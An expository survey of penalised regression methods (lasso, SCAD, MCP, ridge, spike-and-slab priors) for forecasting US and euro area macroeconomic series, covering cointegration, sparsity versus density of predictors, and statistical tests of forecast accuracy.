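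An unrelated random walk cannot follow a change for long, so using a change as the target protects against spurious regression. The heavy penalty on gaps would normally be a problem here, but the weights largely avoid it. The ridge step penalises coefficients in the series' original units, and its penalty becomes small relative to the sample. In the two-variable example with 400 months, a ridge penalty of the size the theory suggests (n^(2/5), or about 11) keeps 95% of each coefficient, so the weights on the pair are close to one.

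SPECS can run with more coefficients than observations, but the theory for the ridge step covers far fewer coefficients. The number of separate trends must grow more slowly than n^(1/4), where n is the number of observations, and the number of stationary predictors, including gaps, more slowly than √n. For 168 months, these expressions are about 3.6 and 13. Smeekes and Wijler acknowledge that the restrictions are a reason for caution about using the method with very many variables, though it worked in their simulations even when the restrictions were exceeded.

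They applied SPECS to unemployment in the Netherlands from January 2004 to December 2017. The statistical office publishes the rate on the 15th of the following month, but Google's figures on searches for terms such as "vacancy" are available sooner. A forecaster can use these figures to estimate the current month's unemployment before its release (nowcasting). The table gives mean squared errors relative to a penalised model that differences every series and leaves out their levels.

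| Method | One lagged change (262 coefficients) | Three lagged changes (436 coefficients) | Six lagged changes (697 coefficients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECS, no group penalty | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| SPECS, group penalty | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Differencing only where a unit-root test suggests it | 1.27 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

SPECS usually forecast better than the model in differences, but only the mean squared error ratios of 0.82 and 0.84 were statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. The best result, an 18% lower mean squared error, corresponds to a typical error about 9% smaller. In simulations where one persistent factor drove all the series, SPECS had errors 2% to 11% higher than those of the model in differences. Including the levels therefore helps when the long-run relationship is strong, but can make forecasts slightly worse when the model is wrong.

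### Penalties that stop growing

Chen and colleagues instead keep everything in levels and change the shape of the penalty. They use SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), which Fan and Li introduced in 2001, and MCP (minimax concave penalty), which Zhang introduced in 2010. Let t be a coefficient multiplied by its predictor's standard deviation. The penalties on it are:

| Method | Small coefficients | Middle range | Large coefficients |
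|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | λ\|t\| | λ\|t\| | λ\|t\| |
| SCAD | λ\|t\|, up to λ | (2aλ\|t\| − t² − λ²) / (2(a − 1)), from λ to aλ | (a + 1)λ²/2, above aλ |
| MCP | λ\|t\| − t²/(2a), up to aλ | – | aλ²/2, above aλ |

Near zero, the SCAD and MCP penalties resemble the lasso, so they can still remove irrelevant predictors. Both penalties become constant once a coefficient's absolute value exceeds aλ, so they don't shrink coefficients larger than that. Chen and colleagues use the usual values of a, which are 3.7 for SCAD and 3 for MCP.

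In the two-variable example with λ = 0.1, the MCP penalty stops growing once |t| reaches 0.3. The true values of t are 8.2 and −8.2, so the MCP penalty is 0.015 for each, or 0.03 in total, compared with about 1.6 for the lasso. Dropping the pair would raise the squared error by 1, so MCP keeps both coefficients at essentially their full size.

The drawback is that the objective can have more than one local minimum. At λ = 0.2, MCP has one at the true coefficients, where the penalty is 0.12, and another near zero, where the lost signal adds about 1 to the objective. Software that starts at zero may stop at the second. Chen and colleagues therefore try five random starting points around the lasso's estimates and keep the one that leads to the lowest objective.

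A penalty with a ceiling can also be too small to prevent overfitting. Suppose the errors have variance one and the forecaster has 400 months and 400 predictors. With λ = 0.04, the MCP penalty is at most 0.0024 per coefficient, or 0.96 for all 400. That is less than the reduction of 1 in mean squared error from fitting every error perfectly. Chen and colleagues rule out such solutions by capping the total penalty at an amount proportional to sλ², where s is the number of relevant predictors.

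With this cap, the best solution provably converges to the true coefficients at the same rate as the oracle estimator. If the relevant coefficients are also large enough, the best solution equals the oracle estimator with probability approaching one. The theory allows more predictors than observations and a mixture of stationary, local-unit-root and cointegrated series. It requires the number of relevant predictors to grow more slowly than n^(1/4), and each small group of series to share trends with only a few others.

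The requirement that the coefficients be "large enough" is demanding. If dependence over time fades exponentially, the coefficients on stationary and cointegrated predictors must exceed s^(3/2)(log p)⁴/√n by a margin that grows with the sample size. With 300 months (n), 300 predictors (p) and one relevant predictor (s), that expression is about 60. Like the bounds for the lasso, the result describes what happens in very long samples.

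In a simulation design with 300 observations and 300 predictors, Chen and colleagues tried a range of λ values for each method. Even at its best λ, the lasso's mean squared forecast error was more than 1.7 times the oracle's, while the lowest errors for SCAD and MCP were close to the oracle's. Poor tuning therefore cannot explain the lasso's result. The gap between the predictors that share a trend contributes as much variance in this design as the unpredictable error, so missing it entirely would by itself double the mean squared error. The lasso's disadvantage should be much smaller when the gap matters less, as in the simulations of the twin adaptive lasso.

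The capped versions of SCAD and MCP did slightly better than the uncapped ones. In practice Chen and colleagues choose the cap that gives the lowest objective. A tighter cap cannot lower the objective's true minimum, so any benefit probably comes from helping the software find a better local minimum.

### Forecasts of euro area unemployment

Chen and colleagues then forecast the monthly euro area unemployment rate one to three months ahead, using data from January 2000 to September 2025. The rate's first-order autoregressive coefficient was 1.002, and a test did not reject a unit root. Their predictors were either 38 euro area series, including the latest unemployment rate, or 368 series that also covered ten member countries. Tests indicated cointegration among the industrial, price and confidence series, but not among the three financial series.

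The table shows root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for forecasts two months ahead. The benchmark in each row is the best of the random walk, the random walk with drift and the autoregression.

| Test period and window | Benchmark | Lasso, 38 | SCAD, 38 | MCP, 38 | Lasso, 368 | SCAD, 368 | MCP, 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2025, 10 years | 0.166 | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.144 | 0.182 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
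| 2015–2025, 10 years | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.146 | 0.153 | 0.195 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| 2015–2025, 15 years | 0.178 | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 2020–2025, 10 years | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| 2020–2025, 15 years | 0.209 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| 2020–2025, 20 years | 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.205 | 0.131 | 0.143 |

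SCAD and MCP had errors 13% to 37% below the benchmark's in this table. They also beat it at the other two horizons in every period and window, though the gain was sometimes small, such as 0.5% to 4% three months ahead with ten-year windows over 2020–2025. With the short list, the lasso beat the benchmark in only 8 of the 18 combinations of period, window and horizon, and with the long list it did so in 4.

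Adding the national series made the lasso less accurate in all 18 combinations but improved the best SCAD or MCP forecast in 12 of them. Cointegration would produce this pattern, because euro area aggregates are close to weighted averages of national series, and much of the information a national series adds is in its difference from the aggregate.

The selected predictors fit the same explanation. With the short list, the lasso kept an average of 2.2 series besides past unemployment, nearly all of them measures of confidence. SCAD and MCP kept about eight, including industrial, financial and price series.

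But it could also matter that SCAD and MCP, unlike the lasso, leave all large coefficients unshrunk, including the one on the latest unemployment rate. With a target this persistent, shrinking that coefficient even slightly produces a noticeable forecast error, whether or not any predictors are cointegrated. The comparison cannot separate this effect from the loss of the gaps. In Uematsu and Tanaka's forecasts of US GDP growth, which used stationary series, the lasso was slightly more accurate than SCAD and MCP. This partial check suggests that the advantage of the newer penalties depends on keeping levels, but that is also when shrinking the target's own lag harms the forecast most.

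The test periods also all include the years from 2020, so the 18 combinations are far from independent. Chen and colleagues report no significance tests for the forecasts.

### Reasons the loss may be smaller in practice

In 2018, Smeekes and Wijler reported more encouraging results for the lasso. They simulated data in which some series had unit roots and some of those were cointegrated, and applied the lasso and related methods without preprocessing. These methods had substantially lower forecast errors than least squares, although they often failed to find the exact cointegrating relationship.

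This result does not contradict the proof that the lasso is inconsistent. Least squares is easy to beat when there are many predictors, because it has so much estimation error. The lasso can lose part of a gap and still forecast better than least squares by removing noise. The result shows that cointegration need not make the lasso useless, but it does not show how much better a method that kept the gap would do.

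Mei and Shi show that stationary predictors correlated with a lost gap can also absorb some of its signal. In the two-variable example, if the lasso drops both random walks but the list contains a stationary series that has a correlation of 0.7 with the gap, that series can recover 0.7², or 49%, of the lost variance. The lasso shrinks its coefficient only slightly. Some gaps, such as the term spread, are also in FRED-MD as separate series, so the lasso does not have to recover them from the levels. The loss is therefore likely to be greatest for gaps that no one has computed.

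Researchers could rerun the euro area test to see how much of the lasso's disadvantage comes from cointegration. They could use least squares to re-estimate the coefficients on the predictors that the lasso selects, which would remove the shrinkage but not restore any gaps that the lasso had dropped. If the new forecasts were as accurate as those of SCAD and MCP, shrinkage of the remaining coefficients would be the main problem. Researchers could also add the obvious gaps as predictors, such as each country's unemployment rate minus the euro area rate. If the lasso then forecast as well as SCAD and MCP, the loss of those gaps would be the better explanation.

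Comparing SCAD and MCP with Mei and Shi's standardised lasso on the same months of US data, with and without 2020, would show whether the large gains in Europe carry over. The standardised lasso already forecast unemployment well from 504 predictors in levels, so it would be harder to improve on than the lasso in the euro area test.

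## Whether the useful predictors are few or many

The lasso can drop most predictors even when all of them matter a little, and ridge regression keeps them all regardless of how many matter, so the number of predictors in either model is poor evidence of how many are useful. A fair test needs a model that can be either sparse or dense.

### A model that can give either answer

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built such a model, and *Econometrica* published the final version in 2021. The method is Bayesian. It starts from a probability distribution for the coefficients, the prior, and the data then update it to a posterior. All predictors have variance one, and the prior for each coefficient is

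βⱼ = 0 with probability 1 − q, and βⱼ ~ N(0, σ²γ²) with probability q

where σ² is the variance of the errors. The parameter q is the share of predictors that the model includes, and γ sets how large their coefficients tend to be, so a smaller γ means more shrinkage. At q = 1 the model is a form of ridge regression. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, after the spike of probability at zero and the wide slab around it.

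The model needs both parameters for the comparison to be fair. If it could not shrink coefficients, it could limit overfitting only by dropping predictors, and the comparison would favor small models almost by construction.

Giannone and colleagues gave q a uniform prior between 0 and 1. They did the same for the share of the target's variance that the predictors explain, which for k candidates is

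R² = qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1)

Suppose R² is 0.2 and there are 130 candidate predictors. A typical coefficient is then 0.19σ in a model with 7 predictors, 0.09σ with 30, and 0.04σ with all 130. The prior does not favour a few large coefficients over many small ones.

The simulations used to check the method had 200 observations and 100 candidate predictors, of which 5, 10 or 100 were relevant. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the target's variance, the estimates of q clustered around the true value. When they explained only 5%, the estimates peaked at zero, so the method overstated sparsity if anything. A lasso with a penalty taken from theory greatly overstated sparsity when all 100 predictors were relevant.

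The method can fail when a few relevant predictors are highly correlated with many irrelevant ones that have little correlation with one another. A combination of the irrelevant predictors can then substitute for the relevant ones, and the posterior may favor a dense model even though the true model is sparse. The totals and components in FRED-MD have some of this structure, although the components are also correlated with one another.

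### Six datasets

| Dataset | Target | Candidates | Observations | Posterior for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | Peaks near 0.23 |
| Macro 2 | GDP growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 countries | Strongly favours values near 1 |
| Finance 1 | US stock returns minus the Treasury bill rate | 16 | 68 years | Almost flat, highest at 1 |
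| Finance 2 | Monthly returns of US firms | 144 | About 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
| Micro 1 | Change in murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very close to 0 |
| Micro 2 | US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Strongly favours values near 1 |

Only the murder data clearly favour a sparse model. Squared income enters that model 65% of the time, and the next most common predictor enters about 10% of the time.

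Macro 1 matters most for forecasters because it consists of FRED-MD series transformed to be stationary. A q of 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors, which is neither sparse nor fully dense. But the data do not identify which 30. If they did, the other 100 would have inclusion probabilities near zero, and no predictor does. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), the same economists' summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes many different models that each use about a quarter of the predictors and forecast about equally well.

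Macro 2 favours including all 60 predictors, but it compares countries over a single 25-year period, so it has little bearing on monthly forecasts.

The authors call sparsity an illusion because, when they forced q to be low, a few predictors stood out more clearly in every dataset. A researcher who assumes that few predictors matter will therefore find a short list, even if the data contain little evidence for it.

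Out-of-sample tests were consistent with the posteriors. For industrial production, Giannone and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 1969, forecast 1970, and repeated this for each of the next 44 years. An average over models of all sizes generally beat an average over models with at most five or ten predictors, except in the murder data. Picking one small model usually did worse still, whether they chose it by posterior probability or with the lasso.

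### How much depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, reran the model on five of the datasets and argued that the prior pushes the results towards dense models. When a predictor's coefficient is close to zero, including the predictor barely changes the fit, so the model often includes it. In Macro 2, one predictor entered the model 62% of the time, with a coefficient as likely to be negative as positive.

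They then added two predictors made of random numbers to each dataset. In Macro 1, the model included one of them 12% of the time and the other 21% of the time. In Macro 2, it included them 56% and 55% of the time.

The Macro 1 figures are about what the prior implies. If q is 0.23 and R² is 0.2, a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others and has an estimated effect of exactly zero starts with a 23% probability of inclusion. With 659 months of data, its odds of inclusion fall by a factor of √(1 + nγ²), or about 2.5, which lowers that probability only to 10%. Even a useless predictor keeps a noticeable chance of inclusion, so q is not a count of useful predictors.

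Fava and Lopes also replaced the normal distribution for non-zero coefficients with a Student t distribution, which allows a few coefficients to be much larger than the rest. With the heaviest tails they tried, only 7 of the 130 predictors in Macro 1 had an inclusion probability above 50%. They note that an economist could read this as a sparse model.

That reading is too strong, because predictors with a probability of inclusion below 50% still add to the average model size. If 7 predictors had a probability of 80% and the other 123 had 15%, the model would include 24 on average. Fava and Lopes say that their results do not contradict the original conclusion, and they agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. Their experiments cast more doubt on the estimated number of useful predictors than on the finding that the data cannot identify which ones are useful.

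*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) also finds that the apparent sparsity depends on the prior. Under every prior tested, the latest value of each series was important for forecasting that series. Only a few of the other series appeared useful under most priors, but the Minnesota priors, which shrink coefficients without setting any to zero, gave denser models. The importance of a target's own past is therefore much better established than the number of other useful predictors.

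### Good forecasts from the wrong model

A sparse model can forecast well even when the true regression coefficients are dense. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) proves that the true coefficients are dense when a few common factors drive both the target and the predictors. In the earlier example of 100 noisy measures of one factor, all 100 have the same small coefficient.

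Suppose the target is that factor plus an unpredictable error with variance one. The best forecast from all 100 series has an error variance of 1.01, and the best from any ten has 1.09. The root mean squared errors differ by only 4%, and 30 years of monthly forecasts may not be enough to detect that difference. Estimating 100 coefficients separately could easily increase the error by more than that. Good lasso forecasts, such as those in the 2008 comparison with ridge regression and factors, are therefore compatible with many predictors being useful.

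Useless predictors can also improve a forecast, so the most accurate model may contain hundreds of variables unrelated to the target. *Benign Overfitting* recommends adding variables of random numbers to a regression that already has many predictors. When the predictors outnumber the observations, the method uses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the past data perfectly. The random variables account for part of that fit, which shrinks the coefficients on the real predictors much as a ridge penalty would.

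### Recoding the same data

The tests of transformations showed that writing the same data in a different form can change a lasso forecast. It can also change whether the true model is sparse. US housing starts are the sum of starts in four regions, so a regression needs only four of these five series. Suppose only starts in the Northeast affect the target, with a coefficient of 1. If the forecaster drops the national total, the true model has one non-zero coefficient. If the forecaster drops the Northeast instead, it has four, because Northeast starts equal the total minus starts in the other three regions.

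Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, examined three published studies that each estimated the effect of one variable while controlling for hundreds or thousands of others. They measured the effect of changing details that make no difference to least squares, such as which category serves as the baseline or whether a variable has its mean subtracted before squaring.

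In a study of abortion and violent crime, the estimated effect ranged from −0.11 to −0.22, depending on which redundant controls researchers dropped. In a study of Black workers' occupations after the Second World War, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, a difference of more than two standard errors. A mathematical proof also shows that a random recoding almost never preserves sparsity. If one of 50 variables matters and a researcher replaces all 50 with randomly chosen combinations of them, the chance that a few of the new variables suffice is less than one in 10²¹. Researchers do not choose combinations at random, but the result means that they need to justify assuming sparsity for the particular coding they use.

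Kolesár and colleagues also propose a test that compares the lasso's residuals with those of least squares. If a few predictors are enough, adding the rest should improve the fit only about as much as chance would. For murder rates, the test gave no evidence against sparsity (p = 0.43), which agrees with the Bayesian result for the same data.

They consider recoding less important for forecasts than for coefficients because forecasters care about average accuracy over many forecasts, which may stay the same even when single forecasts change. Forecasters can also measure that accuracy on later data, whereas nobody observes the true effect of abortion on crime.

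Both reasons apply to macroeconomics, but the second is weaker there because a 30-year test period contains only a few recessions. Recoding can also change average accuracy. In the tests described earlier, replacing lags with moving averages, which combine the same values, hurt linear methods such as the adaptive lasso more often than it helped them. Forecasters should therefore test different codings, as they test different values of λ.

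### When every signal is weak

Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, offer another explanation for the lasso's failures. They study a target with mean zero and predictors so weak that, as the sample grows, ignoring them all and forecasting zero is almost as good as the best possible forecast. They prove that ridge regression with a suitable penalty beats the zero forecast, and that the lasso does not, whatever its penalty.

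An example with 100 uncorrelated predictors shows why. Each coefficient is measured in units of its least-squares standard error. In the weak case, every true coefficient is 0.3. In the strong case, one is 3 and the other 99 are zero. The squared coefficients sum to 9 in both cases. The table shows the expected total squared error of the estimated coefficients.

| Method | 100 weak predictors | One strong predictor |
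|---|---|---|
| Forecast of zero | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Least squares | 100 | 100 |
| Ridge regression, best penalty | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Lasso, shrinking by 1 standard error | 21.1 | 16.9 |
| Lasso, shrinking by 2 standard errors | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Lasso, shrinking by 3 standard errors | 9.01 | 7.1 |

When every true coefficient is 0.3, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares coefficient by about 0.08, which removes almost all the noise and keeps a little of each signal. The lasso keeps only large estimates, and these are mostly due to chance. Heavier shrinkage helps the lasso only by bringing it closer to a forecast of zero. When the shrinkage is 4 standard errors, the lasso drops all 100 predictors in about 99 samples out of 100 and beats a forecast of zero by less than 0.01%. The lasso clearly forecasts better than ridge when there is one strong predictor.

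The strength of the signal matters more here than the number of relevant predictors. Shen and Xiu prove that the lasso also fails when only one predictor is relevant, if its signal is weak enough. With 1,000 observations, their condition for this failure allows a coefficient of up to about 0.26 standard errors. In the same setting, ridge regression with some penalty beats a forecast of zero at least half the time, though the forecaster would not know which penalty in advance. Therefore, if ridge regression beats the lasso, that does not prove that many predictors matter.

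The gain from weak signals is small even for ridge regression. In Shen and Xiu's simplest case, ridge reduces the squared error by a fraction of about (n/p)(R²)², where R² is the share of the variance that the true coefficients would explain. With n = 240 months, p = 121 predictors and an R² of 5%, the reduction is about 0.5%.

Shen and Xiu also compared the methods on updated versions of five of the six datasets above. For the two macroeconomic datasets, the table shows the percentage reduction in squared forecast error relative to each benchmark. A negative number means the benchmark did better.

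| Target | Benchmark | Ridge regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | Past average | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Growth of US industrial production | Autoregression | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth across countries | Average of the other countries in the sample | 6.6% | −14.6% |

The lasso did badly on the cross-country data, mostly because of a few extreme results. Without them, its figure was −0.6%. The lasso and ridge regression did equally well on industrial production, the only monthly macroeconomic series in the test.

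The theory's assumptions may explain this tie. They limit how much variance any combination of the predictors can have, which rules out a factor shared by the whole dataset. In the example with 100 series, the lasso can pick up most of the signal from any few of them, even though each true coefficient is tiny. Weak coefficients therefore harm the lasso less when the predictors move together, as macroeconomic series do.

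### Why lists of selected predictors change

Sampling error can often lead the lasso to select one near-duplicate predictor instead of another, while barely changing the forecast. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, and their true correlations with the target are 0.30 and 0.28. With 240 independent months, the difference between the two sample correlations has a standard error of about 0.02, so the weaker predictor will have the higher sample correlation in about one sample in six.

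*On LASSO for Predictive Regression* has a similar case in real data. It forecasts stock returns with both the dividend-price ratio and the dividend yield, which differ only in the date of the share price. The second round of the twin adaptive lasso can remove predictors that the first round kept. With cross-validation, it removed the dividend yield 25% of the time and the dividend-price ratio 2% of the time. The removal rate also depended on the rule for choosing λ. For the term spread, it was 1% with cross-validation and 31% with the BIC.

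*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) counts how often the lasso selected various predictors of UK inflation.

| Predictor | 1 quarter ahead (14 samples) | 2 quarters ahead (15 samples) | 4 quarters ahead (17 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage growth | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Money growth | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| Change in inflation | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| Import price inflation | 14 | 8 | 0 |
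| Employment growth | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The lasso selects wages and money at every horizon, which makes them more credible predictors than import prices or employment. Some of the other differences between horizons may be real, since import prices could affect inflation quickly and then stop mattering. But the selection also depends on the method. A procedure that tests predictors one at a time selected wages and money too, along with the change in the exchange rate, which the lasso never selected.

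High counts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In Mei and Shi's forecasts of US unemployment, the standardised lasso selected new benefit claims in all 360 of the 20-year windows. But each window shares all but one of its months with the next, and together they span 50 years, which is only long enough for two and a half windows that don't overlap. The count is good evidence that benefit claims were useful throughout the period, but weaker evidence than 360 independent selections would be.

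Short lists can also leave out relevant predictors. *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors* (2020) simulated 200 observations with 12 relevant predictors. Forward selection, which adds one predictor at a time, selected between 5 and 13, with a median of 8. It tended to leave out predictors with small coefficients, with little loss of fit. The number selected by the adaptive lasso varied much more from sample to sample.

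Uematsu and Tanaka add that lags make it harder to select the right predictors, because a relevant value of a series may closely resemble an irrelevant one from another month. They warn that economic interpretations of the lasso's coefficients can then be invalid. If a lasso forecast uses housing permits in the West, an economist can conclude that something correlated with those permits helped, but not that the permits themselves matter.

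### Evidence that would settle the question for one target

A forecaster could start by checking whether the predictors that the lasso drops still contain information. The forecaster would choose a short list from early data, keep it fixed, and then add factors or a ridge regression on all the other series. If the additions clearly improve later forecasts, the short list is not enough. If they do not, the target may depend on only a few predictors, or the remaining signals may be too weak to use. Which explanation is right hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters for claims about the economy.

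A researcher could check whether the lasso selects the same predictors over time by running it separately on US data from 1960–1979, 1980–1999 and 2000–2019. Selecting the same few predictors in all three periods would be strong evidence for sparsity. If the selected predictors differed between periods but each set also forecast well in the other two, that would suggest that the predictors are interchangeable.

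Random predictors are a useful benchmark if they are as persistent as the real ones. Fava and Lopes used only one pair of random predictors for each dataset, and these had no persistence. Simulating hundreds of persistent series would show how often the lasso selects a useless predictor, and therefore which selection counts are higher than chance would produce. The residual test of Kolesár and colleagues could also help when there are fewer predictors than months, but it assumes independent errors and would need to be adapted for time series.

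For the growth of industrial production, the evidence so far favours a model somewhere between sparse and dense, with many possible sets of predictors. The evidence is less informative about the level of unemployment, because none of the six datasets has a persistent target in levels. The model for unemployment may well be closer to sparse once it includes past unemployment. Huang and colleagues' algorithm added only three predictors besides past unemployment, but it stops when the gain is small, so it would also choose only a few if many others mattered slightly. Researchers could test directly whether few or many other predictors matter by keeping past unemployment in every regression of the spike-and-slab model and estimating q for the rest, under both the normal and the Student t prior.

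## Accuracy against simple benchmarks and newer methods

It matters more to a forecaster whether any predictors improve on a forecast from the target's own past values than whether the target depends on few or many of them. Researchers have tested for this improvement with many targets, and their results vary with the target, the period and how carefully they kept later data out of the test.

### Windows and error ratios

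An expanding window keeps every past month, unlike the rolling windows described earlier. Rolling windows adapt faster when the economy changes, but expanding windows have less estimation error. In December 2020, a 20-year rolling window contained no year of high inflation. An expanding window starting in 1960 included the high inflation of 1973–1980, but those 96 months made up only 13% of the window.

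Most studies report the relative RMSPE, which is a method's RMSPE divided by the benchmark's. A ratio of 0.90 means that the typical error is 10% smaller and the mean squared error 19% smaller, and readers can easily mistake one measure for the other.

A low ratio can come from a good forecast or a bad benchmark. Goulet Coulombe warns of this in results for unemployment and industrial production after 2022, when the autoregression forecast badly. The number of lags in the benchmark also matters. Stevanović's ARMA model of inflation includes one lag of inflation and the previous month's shock. Given that model's coefficients for 1960–2020, an autoregression with only one lag would have a one-month-ahead forecast error about 4% larger than the model's. A new method could beat the one-lag benchmark by that much using only past inflation.

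### Keeping later data out of the forecast

Fitting the coefficients on past data is not enough to make a test fair, because later data can leak in through other steps.

- **Scaling.** Suppose a monetary series has a standard deviation over the whole sample that is four times its standard deviation up to 2000. If a researcher standardises once over the whole sample, the lasso penalises that series four times too heavily in a forecast made in 2000.
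- **Factors.** Principal components computed from the whole sample have weights that reflect how the series moved together later.
- **Tuning.** If a researcher reports the λ that gave the lowest error over the test period, the result includes knowledge of that period.
- **Long horizons.** For a 12-month-ahead forecast made in December 2020, the latest usable predictors for fitting the model are those of December 2019, because their target is the latest one known. Pairing the predictors of June 2020 with the target of June 2021 would reveal the future.

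Chi and colleagues split the out-of-sample period in two. They choose the penalty using forecasts for 1980–1999, then keep it fixed and judge the model on forecasts from 2000 onwards. They point out that the results for the first period suffer from look-ahead bias, since they chose the penalty to do well there.

Revised data also leak information that was unavailable when a forecast would have been made. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites evidence that revisions to US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. It also cites a 2018 study of bond returns in which macroeconomic variables lost much of their predictive power when the researchers used the figures available at the time.

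Revised data can make a predictor look more accurate than it would have been in real time. Suppose the final value of a predictor explains 20% of the target's variance, and the first release equals the final value plus an independent error with half the variance of the final value. A regression on final values then has an RMSPE 0.89 times that of forecasting the target's average. For a regression on first releases, the ratio is 0.93. If the forecaster estimates the coefficient on final values but applies it to a first release, the ratio rises to 0.95, which eliminates more than half of the apparent gain.

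A strict test therefore uses the data file that was public on each forecast date, including the gaps left by series that agencies publish late. The researcher must also choose whether to score the forecasts against the target's first published value or a later one. This choice hardly matters for unemployment but can matter a lot for GDP.

Pretrained models add another source of data leakage. A foundation model for time series is a neural network trained in advance on a very large collection of series, so that users can apply it to a new series with little or no fitting. If the collection included US inflation up to 2023, a test on 2021 is not out of sample. Language models have the same problem, because their training text includes discussion of what happened. Stevanović asked two language models to forecast 2021 inflation in the role of an older or a younger economist. The comparison between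 roles relies on the assumption that the leakage affected both equally.

### Testing whether a difference is larger than chance

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It starts from the difference in squared errors in each month,

dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

where e₁ is the benchmark's error and e₂ is the rival's. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/P), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

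Here P is the number of forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance between d and its value k months earlier. The formula includes the covariances because forecasts several months ahead overlap. Two three-month-ahead forecasts made in consecutive months share two months of future shocks, so their errors tend to be large together.

The statistic rejects too often in small samples. In 1997 Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying it by

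√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

and comparing the result with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose a researcher has 40 three-month-ahead forecasts. The benchmark's mean squared error is 0.100 and the lasso's is 0.080, so the lasso's RMSPE is 11% lower and d̄ is 0.020. If γ₀ is 0.0036, γ₁ is 0.0018 and γ₂ is 0.0009, then V is 0.0090, the standard error is 0.015, and the statistic is 1.33. The correction lowers it to 1.25, below the critical value of 2.02 for a 5% test. Ignoring the overlap would have given 2.11, which looks significant. With the same average gain, the researcher would need about 95 forecasts, or nearly eight years' worth, to reach significance.

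A larger gain in accuracy can be less statistically significant than a smaller one. In Goulet Coulombe's forecasts of US unemployment one quarter ahead for 2007–2019, one method had an RMSPE 33% lower than the autoregression's and a test statistic of 1.86, while a random forest had an RMSPE only 14% lower but a test statistic of 2.53. The random forest's gain varied less from quarter to quarter.

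#### Nested models

Comparing the lasso with an autoregression raises another difficulty. If the lasso's candidates include the target's lags, the autoregression is the special case in which every other coefficient is zero. Econometricians call such models nested. Write ŷ₁ for the autoregression's forecast and ŷ₂ for the larger model's. Then

e₂² = e₁² + 2e₁(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²

If the extra predictors are useless, the larger model cannot predict the autoregression's errors, so the middle term averages about zero. The last term is still positive because the larger model's forecast contains estimation noise. The larger model therefore has a higher mean squared error on average, which biases the Diebold–Mariano statistic against it when the statistic is used to test whether the predictors contain any information.

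Clark and West's 2007 adjustment removes that last term:

fₜ = e₁ₜ² − [e₂ₜ² − (ŷ₁ₜ − ŷ₂ₜ)²]

The test rejects the autoregression at the 5% level if the average of f is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. The test was derived for regressions without penalties, so it is approximate for the lasso.

A significant result does not mean that the larger model forecast better. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.100 for the autoregression and 0.102 for the larger model, and the squared difference between their forecasts averages 0.008. The average of f is then 0.100 − (0.102 − 0.008) = 0.006, which is positive even though the larger model did worse. The predictors contain some information, but the larger model's forecasts respond to it too strongly. A forecast with a weight of 0.375 on the larger model and 0.625 on the autoregression would have a mean squared error of 0.0989, lower than either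 model's.

#### Many rivals

Testing 20 methods against one benchmark raises the risk of false discoveries. If all 20 are exactly as accurate as the benchmark and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, compares all the methods together. The researcher tests whether all methods in the set are equally accurate, using resampled data to allow for the number of comparisons. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the researcher removes the worst method and repeats the process until the test no longer rejects. In repeated samples, a 90% set contains the best method at least 90% of the time. When the test period is short or contains one huge error, the set often keeps nearly every method because such data give little basis for ranking them.

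### Earlier results by target

Forecasters long doubted that large datasets improve inflation forecasts. Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) challenged this view in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, which uses the FRED-MD series to forecast monthly US inflation from 1990 to 2015 at horizons of one month to a year. Methods with many predictors, including the lasso and ridge regression, beat a random walk and an autoregression fairly consistently. The random forest was the most accurate, with mean squared errors up to about 30% below those of the simple benchmarks, equivalent to an RMSPE ratio of about 0.84.

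*How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2022) examines which features of the newer methods make forecasts more accurate. It covers industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and the term spread from 1980 to 2017, at horizons of one month to two years. Nonlinearity helped most, especially when uncertainty was high, financial markets were under stress or house prices were falling. Ordinary factors handled large sets of predictors at least as well as penalties such as the lasso's.

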